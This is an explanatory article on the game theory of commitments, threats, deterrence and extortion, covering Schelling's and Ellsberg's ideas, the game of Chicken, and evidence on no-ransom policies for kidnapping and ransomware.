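# Pre-commitment and deterrence against extortion, defection and first strikes

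## What are commitments, threats and deterrence?

Pre-commitment means removing or penalising some of one's own later options in advance. Deterrence means keeping another agent from acting by the prospect of how one would respond. Responding usually has a downside for the responder, so an adversary has reason to doubt that the response will come, and a commitment made beforehand can remove that doubt. Economists and strategists worked out much of the theory in the late 1950s with nuclear war in mind, but it applies about as well to labour strikes, ransom demands and disciplining children. The economist Thomas Schelling drew on all of these in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which established many of the terms.

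Suppose two men demand a weekly payment from a shopkeeper and hint that they will burn down the shop if the shopkeeper refuses. The men are the threateners, the shopkeeper is their target, the payment is the demand, and the fire is the harm. Carrying out the threat also has a cost for the men, because they could go to prison and couldn't collect payments from a burnt-out shop. Once the shopkeeper has refused, setting the fire gains them nothing from this shop, though it may make other shopkeepers on the street more willing to pay.

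That cost makes their remark a threat in the strict sense. For Schelling, a threat is a statement that the speaker will do something if the other side misbehaves, even though the speaker would plainly prefer not to do it when the moment came. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, since she has every reason to call. If she says she will shoot, she is threatening him. Unlike a plain commitment, which fixes what one will do, a threat fixes how one will respond, so it only works if the other side has to move first.

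A promise also binds the speaker to do something unwelcome later, but for the other side's benefit. Most threats include a promise. The shopkeeper has no reason to pay if the men will burn the shop regardless, so "pay or we burn it" has to imply "and if you pay, we won't". Promises can be as hard to make believable as threats. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to identify him but has no way to make the oath binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed over or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor. The speaker has to follow through on a promise when it works, but on a threat only when it fails.

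Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's companion term, uses a threat to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. In his example, I can deter you from driving on by parking across your lane, which leaves the decision to collide to you. To make you move out of my lane, I have to arrange matters so that I will hit you unless you move, which is harder. Compellence therefore often means starting the punishment and continuing until the target gives way. It also needs a deadline, as the lecture notes *Credible commitments* illustrate with a story from the Cuban missile crisis. When the Soviets told Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that an answer would come "in due course", he replied that he would wait until hell froze over. This was a poor threat because the Soviets needed the delay to get their missiles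 working.

Extortion is gaining a concession by threatening a harm that one would otherwise have no reason to inflict. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes, the payoffs once the threat has been made match those of a trade. The target pays, the threatener holds off, and both do better than in the worst case. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a short online essay, separates the two by adding the default, meaning what happens if nobody threatens anything. In extortion, the target's surrender must be the threatener's best outcome and must leave the target worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either the default or backing down. A shopkeeper who pays protection money, for example, is buying back the safety he had before he was threatened. The distinction therefore depends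 heavily on what counts as the default, which people in real disputes often disagree about.

### Why a costly threat lacks credibility

A threat is credible when the other side believes it because the threatener will, or must, carry it out. But a rational threatener often has no reason to do so. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) illustrate this problem with a two-move game in *Credible Threats*. The first player either shares a sum of money or grabs most of it. If she grabs, the second player either accepts what is left or punishes her by destroying everything.

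| What happens | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Share | $7 | $13 |
| Grab, then accept | $17 | $3 |
| Grab, then punish | $0 | $0 |

The second player would like to threaten to punish a grab. Game theorists test such a threat by backward induction, which means solving the last move first and working back. After a grab, the second player chooses between $3 and nothing, so he accepts the $3. The first player foresees this, so she is choosing between $7 and $17, and she grabs.

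The game has another Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome: she shares, and he plans to punish any grab. Neither could gain by changing plans alone, but only because she never grabs and he never has to carry out the punishment. In the 1960s the German economist Reinhard Selten, who had been reading Schelling, introduced a requirement called subgame perfection that rules this pair out. It requires a strategy to be a best response at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of the renewed interest in games without binding agreements to Schelling's book, because its examples depended on timing and information that the usual mathematics left out. For example, if the game above is written as a single simultaneous choice of plans, the empty threat looks as good as any other.

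This argument assumes that players care only about money, and Dufwenberg and colleagues think that is wrong about people. In their model, a disappointed player gets angry, and an angry player enjoys his own money less the more the offender has made. Suppose the second player expected to get $13. After a grab he can get at most $3, a disappointment of 10, and the grabber would get $17. Accepting is then worth 3 minus 170 times his sensitivity to anger, so a sensitivity just above 3/170, or about 0.018, is enough to make him prefer destruction. Had he expected the grab all along, he would feel no disappointment and would take the $3. A spoken threat can therefore matter by changing what both players expect. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, threats changed the players' stated expectations, raised the rate of costly punishment and deterred grabbing. Backward induction thus shows that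 a threat lacks credibility given certain payoffs, but not that the people making it are bluffing.

### Ways of becoming credible

Still, a government or a firm can hardly rely on anger, and commitment is the more deliberate remedy. Andreou points out in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that committing to an option seems redundant if one would prefer it anyway, and irrational if one would not. But a commitment helps the person who makes it by changing what somebody else does. If the second player were somehow unable to accept $3, he would get $13.

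The most direct way to make a threat credible is to destroy the option of backing down. An army can burn the bridge behind it, or a government can post a garrison that is too small to win and unable to escape. Because the threatener can no longer back down, nobody needs to trust its resolve.

A threatener can also let someone with different incentives decide whether to carry out the threat. Schelling gives the example of a motorist who cannot plausibly threaten to sue over a dented car, while the insurance company can, because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents. Another of his examples is giving sadists the power to punish.

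A contract can commit someone to a position by penalizing him for giving in. Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the house would cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, so he would walk away, and a seller who understands this must accept $16,000 or keep the house. But the seller can offer the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the bet would pay him nothing. A contract therefore binds only to the extent that the people who could release someone from it are unreachable or unwilling. It is harder to buy a release from a law. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which reduced the pirates' chances of being paid, though it may seem cruel to their victims.

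Reputation is the most common commitment device and probably the least precise. The threatener carries out a threat now, even when doing so hurts him, because people he will deal with later are watching. Dividing a large threat into small ones helps, because he can show that he will follow through by punishing the first few transgressions, at little harm to himself. Schelling notes that a donor is easier to believe when he threatens to trim the budget a little after each misuse of funds than when he threatens to end all aid.

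Automatic mechanisms take the decision away from everybody. The standard defensive example is the time lock on a bank vault, which makes it useless to threaten the manager because he cannot open the vault. When the mechanism is used to make a threat, it may include an element of chance. The threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" convinces nobody. Schelling argues that rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the person rocking it accepts a small risk of drowning but would never choose to drown for certain.

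Daniel Ellsberg reached a similar list largely independently in public lectures in Boston in 1959. He treated blackmail and deterrence as one activity, coercion, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or lets it go. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) argues that threats are inherently implausible and gives four ways to overcome this. The two familiar ways are to bind oneself irrevocably and to put up a forfeit. The third is to leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener. The fourth is to seem irrational, which is easy for a threatener who really is, as Ellsberg said of Hitler, but very hard for anyone else to fake.

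### Chicken

The game of Chicken reduces commitment to a single move. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each must go straight or swerve. Each cell lists driver A's payoff first, then driver B's.

| | B goes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **A swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. A should go straight if B is going to swerve, collecting 5 instead of 0, and swerve if B is going straight, losing 1 instead of 100. If neither driver randomises, there are two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur, because each driver's best choice depends on what she expects the other to do. She does better to swerve if she thinks the chance of the other going straight is above 5 in 104, a little under 5%.

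Now suppose A pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it. She can no longer swerve, so B must choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 100 by crashing. He swerves, and A gets 5. She has gained by removing one of her own options. This works only if B sees the wheel in time and can still swerve. If he was looking at his dashboard, or had already thrown out his own wheel, A has guaranteed the crash.

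### The condition for deterrence

Ellsberg opened one of his lectures with the story of a New York bank robbery, which Casselman recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. In December 1958, an elderly woman passed a teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, that she would throw it in his face, and that two men with her would make sure somebody got shot. The teller filled a paper bag with $3,420. She dropped the bag outside and ran away when a passer-by tried to hand it back.

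Whether the teller was right to pay depends on how likely he thought the woman was to punish him for resisting. In Casselman's illustrative numbers, he loses 20 if he complies, 100 if he resists and is punished, and nothing if he resists and is not punished. If *p* is the probability he gives to being punished for resisting, his average loss from resisting is 100*p*, so he should comply whenever *p* is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The woman only had to convince him that the chance of her throwing the acid was better than one in five.

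Deterrence follows the same arithmetic. Let *G* be what the target gains by acting if nothing happens to it afterwards, and *H* the harm that punishment would do to it. The target holds back when

*p* × *H* > *G*,

that is, when the expected punishment exceeds the gain from acting. For the teller *G* is 20 and *H* is 100. Schelling has a version in which the gain is 1 and punishment leaves the target *X* below where holding back would have left it, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + *X*). With the teller's numbers *X* is 4, and the answer is again 1/5.

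The inequality leaves out the promise not to harm a target that complies. If the target thinks it may suffer the same harm with probability *r* even when it complies, only the difference between *p* and *r* deters it, and the condition becomes (*p* − *r*) × *H* > *G*. Under a secret ballot, a voter who cannot prove how he voted knows that any punishment would be unrelated to his vote, so *p* equals *r* and no threat is large enough to deter him.

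Four requirements follow. The threatener must be able to inflict *H*. The threat must be credible to the target, because *p* is the target's estimate. The threatener must also communicate the threat in time; Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Finally, the target must mind the punishment. Schelling quotes a Victorian history of India on the Bhats and Chárans, revered bards who carried bullion through dangerous country in Gujarat. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to gash his own limbs and, if necessary, stab himself in the heart. Carrying out the threat would have hurt him far more than the robbers, but it generally worked, only because they dreaded being responsible for a bard's blood.

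Making *H* enormous is no substitute for the rest. A punishment out of all proportion to the offence is hard to believe in, so *p* falls as *H* rises, even though in principle a threat can't be too big if it succeeds and never has to be carried out. Deterrence can also fail when the inequality holds on paper. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) listed what could still lead to a Soviet nuclear attack when American estimates showed that waiting was worth more to Moscow than striking. The estimates might be mistaken, the circumstances behind them might change, or somebody might act on impulse or without orders. He therefore wanted a wide margin between the value of waiting and the value of striking, which leaves room for error in the estimates and gives the other side a reason to take more care over false alarms and its own subordinates.

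## Can a policy of never paying stop extortion?

Suppose a threatener demands 30 from a target and threatens harm worth 100 if the target refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 10, but it has bound itself to do so. An ordinary target pays, since losing 30 is better than losing 100, and the threatener gains 30. If the target has bound itself never to pay, the same threat costs the target 100 and the threatener 10. A threatener that knows this in advance has no reason to make the threat, so the target keeps its money and suffers no harm. The commitment helps the target only by deterring threats. If a threat arrives anyway, the commitment leaves the target 70 worse off than paying would have.

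### How many targets have to refuse

Threateners often can't tell in advance who will refuse. If a share *r* of targets refuse and the threatener approaches them all, a threat earns on average

30(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 30 − 40*r*,

which stays positive until *r* reaches 3/4. This is a fairly discouraging number. If 60% of targets refuse, most threats fail and six targets in ten suffer the full harm, yet extortion still earns 6 per threat. For a demand *D* and a cost *C*, threats stop paying once *r* exceeds *D*/(*D* + *C*). The harm to the target doesn't appear in the formula because the threatener doesn't bear it.

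As extortion gets cheaper, a larger share of targets must refuse to pay before it becomes unprofitable. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and leaving the files locked costs the criminals almost nothing. With a cost of 1 instead of 10, threats stay profitable until about 97% of targets refuse. In *Ransomware attacks as n-person prisoner's dilemmas*, von Csefalvay also concludes that ransomware and express kidnapping would fail as businesses only if an unrealistically large share of the population refused to pay.

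Targets, in turn, can make threats more expensive to carry out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats a counterthreat that is certain to be carried out as a change to the original payoffs. Suppose the target will respond to the harm by destroying 40 units of the threatener's wealth, at a cost of 20 to itself. The threatener's cost of carrying out the threat rises to 50, and threats stop being profitable once 37.5% of targets refuse. But each threat that is carried out now costs the target 120.

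### Which targets should commit

A single target cares less about the overall profits of extortion than about how often it will be threatened itself. Suppose a target known to pay always receives a threat, while a committed refuser still receives one with probability *u*, because the threatener may have missed the announcement, disbelieved it, or sent demands to everybody without checking. A payer loses 30 and a refuser loses 100*u* on average, so refusing is better only if *u* is below 0.3. In this game, a commitment that prevents half of all threats therefore leaves the target worse off, with an average loss of 50 instead of 30.

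Even targets that pay are rarely certain to face a threat. If a payer's chance is *t*, the comparison is between 100*u* for refusing and 30*t* for paying, so refusing is better when *u* is less than 30% of *t*. A firm that would expect one threat every ten years as a payer would need refusal to reduce that to less than one every 33 years.

| Demand | Harm to target | Cost to threatener | Threats lose money if the share refusing is above | Refusing beats always facing a threat and paying if *u* is below |
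|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 10 | 75% | 30% |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 97% | 30% |
| 30 | 100 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 75% | 3% |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 33% | 5% |

A target that stands to lose far more than the threatener demands should usually not commit. With 1,000 at stake and a demand of 30, a commitment is worth making only if it deters the threat more than 97% of the time. This is a problem because a threatener would probably pick such a target first. If the demand is nearly as large as the harm, the target loses little more by refusing than by paying, so it can commit even if the commitment often fails.

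The threatener chooses the demand, so it can discourage commitments by asking for less. At a demand of 5, hardly any target would find it worthwhile to commit. But the threatener then earns less from each target that pays, and threats lose money once a third of targets refuse. The threatener's cost of carrying out a threat doesn't enter the target's threshold directly, though it probably affects *u*. If that cost is high, the threatener has reason to find out which targets will refuse, and if it is close to zero, the threatener can threaten known refusers too.

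### When the threatener is free to back down

All this assumed that the threatener had bound itself. In Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002), the threatener can't commit to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, or to holding off if the target pays, and it can do the harm only once. If doing the harm would leave the threatener worse off at all, it extracts nothing, because the target knows that it will back down. So if the threatener in the game above were unbound, the target could safely refuse without committing to a policy of refusal.

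The outcome changes if the threatener would gain from doing the harm. Suppose a blackmailer could sell a damaging secret to a newspaper for 20. In Schelling's terms, the blackmailer is giving a warning. If the two sides will deal with each other for a known number of rounds, the victim still pays nothing, and the blackmailer sells at once. *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, works through what appears to be the same model by backward induction. In the last round the blackmailer will sell whether or not the victim has paid, so the victim doesn't pay. The blackmailer therefore has nothing to gain by waiting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

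Shavell and Spier found that when there is no last round, there is an equilibrium in which the victim pays a little every round and the blackmailer keeps quiet because selling the secret would end the payments. If both sides value each later payment at 90% of the one before, the payment can be anywhere from roughly 2 to 10 a round. The low end is worth about 20 in total, the same as the newspaper's offer, and the high end is worth 100, equal to the full harm. One large payment would achieve nothing, since the blackmailer could take it and sell the secret anyway. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, note that some medieval cities bought peace with annual contributions to stronger neighbours. They add that such an arrangement may fail if the payments further strengthen the stronger side, because the weaker side then has reason to fight early.

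For these victims, a commitment never to pay would be a mistake unless it prevented the blackmailer from acquiring the secret. In *The Ransom Cap*, Dewan (2026) finds a compromise in the Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, which forbids communities to redeem captives for more than their value. Dewan models captors who can sell a captive as a slave. If the market price is 20, a ransom of 20 frees the captive without making capture more profitable. Captors would reject a lower offer and sell the captive, while a higher offer would attract more captors. Dewan concludes that refusing all ransom is best only if the captive has no resale value, as with a soldier held for a prisoner exchange. The case for never paying is therefore strongest when the extortionist gains nothing unless the victim pays.

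### How extortionists become credible

Shavell and Spier's reassuring result about threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out depends on the harm being all or nothing. Schwarz and Sonin let the threatener take a visible step that might set off the disaster, which they compare to shooting over somebody's head. In the game above, a step with a 1% chance of causing the harm means an expected loss of 0.1 for the threatener and 1 for the target. If nothing happens, the threatener can take another step, so the target has reason to pay a small sum to prevent it. The prospect of such payments can make the step worth taking. In the model, a threatener who can take enough of these steps may be able to extract everything the target stands to lose, even though the disaster would hurt them both. Schwarz and Sonin also find that the payments vanish if the threatener can do harm only a fixed number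 of times.

An extortionist can also pay for the means of violence in advance. *The market for extortions* (2001) credits the economists Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas with extending Schelling's analysis to explain why victims sometimes refuse and violence follows. In their 1997 model, a gang decides whether to invest in these means before it approaches anyone, and its potential victims can't be sure whether it did. With only a few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. When there are many, every subgame-perfect equilibrium involves extortion and some expected loss from violence.

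For example, if enforcers cost 300 to hire and each victim pays 30, the gang needs more than ten paying victims to make a profit. It can't count on everyone paying without question, because a gang could then save the 300 and bluff, and victims who realised this would stop paying. Some victims therefore refuse, and some of them face a gang that did hire enforcers, so violence can occur even when nobody has miscalculated. The gang also doesn't need a reputation from earlier dealings, which other models of extortion rely on.

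### When the hostage is worth too much

Governments that promise never to negotiate with hostage-takers expect, much as in the opening example, that kidnappers who can't win concessions will stop taking hostages. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to bind itself this way. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe Lapan and Sandler's game in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first chooses how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempted kidnapping is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. If they take a hostage, the government either concedes or refuses.

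The pledge is hard to keep because the government makes it before knowing whom the terrorists will seize. Suppose the government loses 30 by conceding, as before, and another 90 in votes and reputation by breaking its pledge. It will then refuse to concede for a hostage whose loss it values at 100, but concede for one whose loss it values at 200. Economists call such a pledge time-inconsistent because the government sincerely prefers it beforehand but later prefers to break it. According to Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, the pledge is fully credible only if the government always loses more by conceding than by refusing, and that depends on which hostages the terrorists take and how many.

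Kidnapping can be worthwhile even if the government usually keeps its pledge. If kidnappers gain 30 from a concession and lose 10 from a refusal, they break even when the government concedes for one hostage in four. This is the same 3/4 threshold as before, except that here one government refuses three-quarters of the time, whereas there three-quarters of a population always refused. Kidnappers can also choose whom to seize, so they will look for the hostages the government is least willing to lose.

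The record of broken pledges fits this. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen, in 1985 and 1986. Israel also had a policy of not negotiating, but it was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974. Sandler and Arce suggest that a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding could take the choice away from the government. In the example, raising the penalty from 90 to 200 would make the government keep its pledge even for the hostage valued at 200. The government would then have to accept the loss of that hostage whenever deterrence failed, and it could still break the pledge for a more valuable one.

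Besides a credible pledge, Lapan and Sandler's analysis requires that the government know its payoffs in advance, that it spend enough on security to stop kidnappings from succeeding, and that terrorists gain only from concessions. If the publicity from a failed negotiation is worth 15 to them, their loss of 10 becomes a gain of 5, and even a government that never gives way won't deter them. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

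An imperfect pledge can still be useful alongside security. Suppose the government concedes half the time. A successful kidnapping then earns the terrorists 10 on average, so they carry on. Now suppose guards foil half of all attempts, and the terrorists lose 20 on each foiled attempt. If the government always conceded, an attempt would still earn them 5 on average. If it concedes only half the time, they lose 5 on average, so the guards and the pledge together deter kidnappings that neither would deter alone.

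### Why individuals refuse too little

Suppose the threatener that can't tell payers from refusers faces 100 targets, of whom 60 refuse. It threatens all of them, since each threat earns 6 on average. If one more target refuses, that target loses 100 instead of 30, and the average falls to 5.6. Its extra loss of 70 makes extortion slightly less profitable, but it benefits from this no more than any other target does. If 76 targets refused, the threats would stop and all 100 would be safe. But a target that can't count on the others does better by paying and hoping they refuse.

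Refusal is thus a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Paying a ransom, by contrast, harms others. In the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers*, a researcher named Dey compares it to a paper factory that pollutes a river without compensating the fishermen downstream. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) found in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged further kidnappings. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes protection against extortion as a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by leaving the effort to others. It predicts that the most vulnerable will contribute most, because they would gain most from a world with fewer threats. That seems plausible for spending on policing or research, but less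 so for refusal itself, since the most vulnerable also lose most when they refuse.

In Dewan's model, affection makes the problem worse because a captive's family will pay more than the captive is worth to the community as a whole, so the community must restrict what its own members pay. Rabbinic authorities disagreed about whether a rich man could ransom himself at any price with his own money. Those who allowed it reasoned that he was not using communal funds. Dewan sides with their opponents on the incentives, because captors who learn that the rich will pay above the market price have a reason to target them.

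A target has a better private reason to commit if threateners can see that it refuses, because it can then lower *u* for itself. Some of the threats it avoids may go to its neighbours instead. Sandler and Arce describe a similar effect with security spending. Terrorists choose the least fortified embassy, so every country fortifies, and a group determined to attack someone still finds a target.

Governments can try to correct the incentive by taxing ransom payments or forbidding them. With a tax of 80, a ransom of 30 would cost the target 110 in total, and the target would rather suffer the harm. But if the attacker cuts its demand to 15, the total falls to 95 and the target pays. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion from a microeconomic model. Taxes or subsidies could work against attackers who don't adjust, but strategic attackers may respond in ways that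 make victims more willing to pay, in which case prohibition may be the only remedy.

In the game above, a ban on paying helps only if it is widely obeyed. If all 100 targets pay, they lose a total of 3,000. If 76 refuse because of a ban, the threats stop and the targets lose nothing. If only 70 refuse, each threat still earns the threatener 2, so the threats continue and the targets lose 7,900.

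## What does the record of no-ransom policies show?

If refusing to pay deters extortion, those who refuse should face fewer threats than they would have if they paid. Nobody can observe how many threats they would have faced, so researchers compare refusers with payers, or the years before a policy with the years after it. They have several decades of kidnapping cases to compare, but the ransomware bans are recent, and much of the evidence on them concerns payments, which can fall while attacks rise.

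### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping comes from Brandt and colleagues, who studied political kidnappings worldwide from 1978 to 2013. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. The last two groups overlap heavily. Their model estimates how much kidnappers' success in winning concessions adds to the underlying rate of kidnapping, which can shift at certain dates. It estimates that these successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gives in to get one hostage back will have about one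 more taken.

The groups differed less in practice than in their declared policies. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won concessions.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
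| Ten countries reported to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, hostage-takers who seized Americans won concessions slightly more often than those who seized citizens of countries with a reputation for paying, even though the US government had ruled out concessions in 1973. Jenkins suggests that the American figure includes concessions by other governments as well as the Reagan administration's secret arms deals. The period after 2001 is therefore the better test of refusal, although even then the difference was only between about one case in nine for Americans and one in four for the others.

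Brandt and colleagues estimate that the United States and Britain avoided an increase in kidnappings of up to 87%. They don't claim that kidnappings of Americans fell. Americans remained the most frequent victims, with 84 taken after 2001, and Sandler told Horner that they would be the top target whatever their government did.

### Does announcing a refusal reduce them?

The American no-ransom policy began in March 1973, when Palestinian gunmen in Khartoum seized a group of diplomats and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, found no sign in the raw counts that refusing ransom deters kidnapping. A database of terrorist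 incidents lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, with no clear change after the policy began. It lists 149 for Britain, which also refuses to pay, compared with 143 for France and 108 for Germany, which reportedly pay.

This is weak evidence that refusal has no effect. The counts don't adjust for how many citizens of each country live or travel in dangerous places, and Americans are probably more exposed than Germans. The numbers are also small, with about eight Americans kidnapped a year and annual totals ranging from 1 to 19. If the policy had prevented a quarter of kidnappings, there would have been two or three fewer a year, a difference too small to detect with that much variation.

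Jenkins considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing them prevents it, and the case histories seem to support him. In September 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Within about a year and a half, kidnappers had also won the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Uruguay refused such demands, but its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. According to Jenkins, refusal may fail to deter kidnappers because they don't know of the policy, don't believe it, or want something other than a concession.

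### What happened to the hostages

The harm from refusing to pay is easier to see. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. Among those held by jihadist groups, 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain were freed, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State held four Americans in Syria. It murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages.

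Some of this gap must reflect jihadists' hatred of the United States. But as Jenkins notes, *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015) points out that jihadists regard France similarly and still released far more of its citizens. France also provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2010 it resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after the failed raid that marked the change.

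These figures can be combined with the estimates of deterrence. Suppose kidnappers would take 100 citizens of a country that refuses and 187 if it conceded, which is Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate. If 19% of the conceding country's hostages don't get out, it loses about 36 people. If 75% of the refusing country's hostages don't get out, it loses 75. Refusal would save hostages on balance only if the policy itself accounted for less than about 17 points of the 56-point gap between those rates. This calculation is crude and leaves out anyone the kidnappers later kill using the ransom money, but it suggests that a policy can deter many kidnappings and still leave more hostages dead or in captivity.

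### Bans on paying by families

In March 1991 Italy made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family, but kidnappings had begun to decline well before then. According to official figures in The Irish Times' *The ransom option*, 631 people were kidnapped from 1969 to 1991, and 38 in the years that followed. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) shows the earlier decline, with 511 ransom kidnappings from 1974 to 1984, or 46 a year, and only 102 in the following decade. Even if all 102 had happened before 1991, the rate would already have fallen to about 17 a year between 1985 and 1990.

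Other things were changing too. The drugs trade offered gangs safer profits, the police had become better organised, and kidnappers faced harsher prison terms. In one case, state forces killed an entire gang before it could carry out a planned abduction. The law also did not introduce asset freezes, which magistrates could already impose at their discretion. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the law explains little by itself, and that ransom payments probably continued. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that, in one later case, the kidnappers of the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini cut off part of both his ears and collected five billion lire despite the freeze.

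The law may have shortened kidnappings. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examined 134 cases in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 and found that captivity was significantly shorter after freezing families' assets became compulsory. However, the study included only victims who survived, so it would miss any hostages who were killed because their families couldn't pay.

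Nigeria's experience is more discouraging. OCCRP's *Surge in Nigeria* (2024) reported 7,568 abductions in a year and more than $1 million in ransoms, despite a 2022 law against paying. The consultancy SBM Intelligence, which compiled those figures, counted 4,722 victims the next year and 7,825 the year after, according to Nairametrics (2026). Abductions fell by more than a third and then rose by two-thirds while the law stayed the same. The ban hasn't stopped either kidnapping or payment, though we can't tell from these totals whether there would have been more of both without it.

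### Ransomware

More ransomware victims are refusing to pay. According to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis estimated that payments totaled around $820 million in 2025, falling for the second year in a row. It also found that fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest share on record.

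A fall in payments doesn't imply fewer attacks. If 100 attacks in which half the victims pay become 160 attacks in which 30% pay, the number of payers falls from 50 to 48 while attacks rise by 60%. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an official British survey published in 2025 showed ransomware becoming more common. These attacks cost so little that a refusal rate a little above 70% is well below the level at which they would become unprofitable in the earlier model. Since most victims are under no ban, the fall in payments is also poor evidence for bans, as better backups could have the same effect.

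IT-Administrator's *UK*, a German trade-press article, notes that North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022. National payment totals can't isolate the effect of bans in two states. A proper test would compare attacks on public bodies in those states with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after 2022.

On 3 December 2026, Britain announced plans for a wider ban on ransom payments. It would cover the whole public sector and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations, and would include payments to criminals who steal data without locking any files. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that violators could face fines, while private firms outside the ban could still pay but would have to tell the authorities. The government intends to put the ban in its National Security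 Bill but has given no timetable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*.

It is uncertain whether the ban will deter anyone. At an early 2025 workshop run by RUSI, a London defence institute, some of the 38 participants doubted that it would, because most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain. A ban won't deter attackers who don't check whether a victim is allowed to pay, a problem discussed later. British victims are also probably less than a tenth of the world total, so the gangs would lose little income. Many British government departments were already banned from paying, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

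### Why the effects are hard to measure

Attackers may respond to a refusal by choosing other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas switched from targeting officials to targeting corporate executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins calls this a diversionary effect. Security experts expect gangs in Britain to shift to private firms in a similar way.

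Displacement can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose criminals attack 100 hospitals and 100 private firms a year, and a ban on payments by hospitals leads them to switch 30 attacks to firms. Hospitals now suffer 70 attacks and firms 130. A researcher comparing the two groups would find 46% fewer attacks on hospitals, even though the total is still 200. The kidnapping estimates may have the same flaw. If kidnappers pass over an American and take a Frenchman instead, the gap between countries that refuse to pay and countries that pay widens, but the number of kidnappings stays the same.

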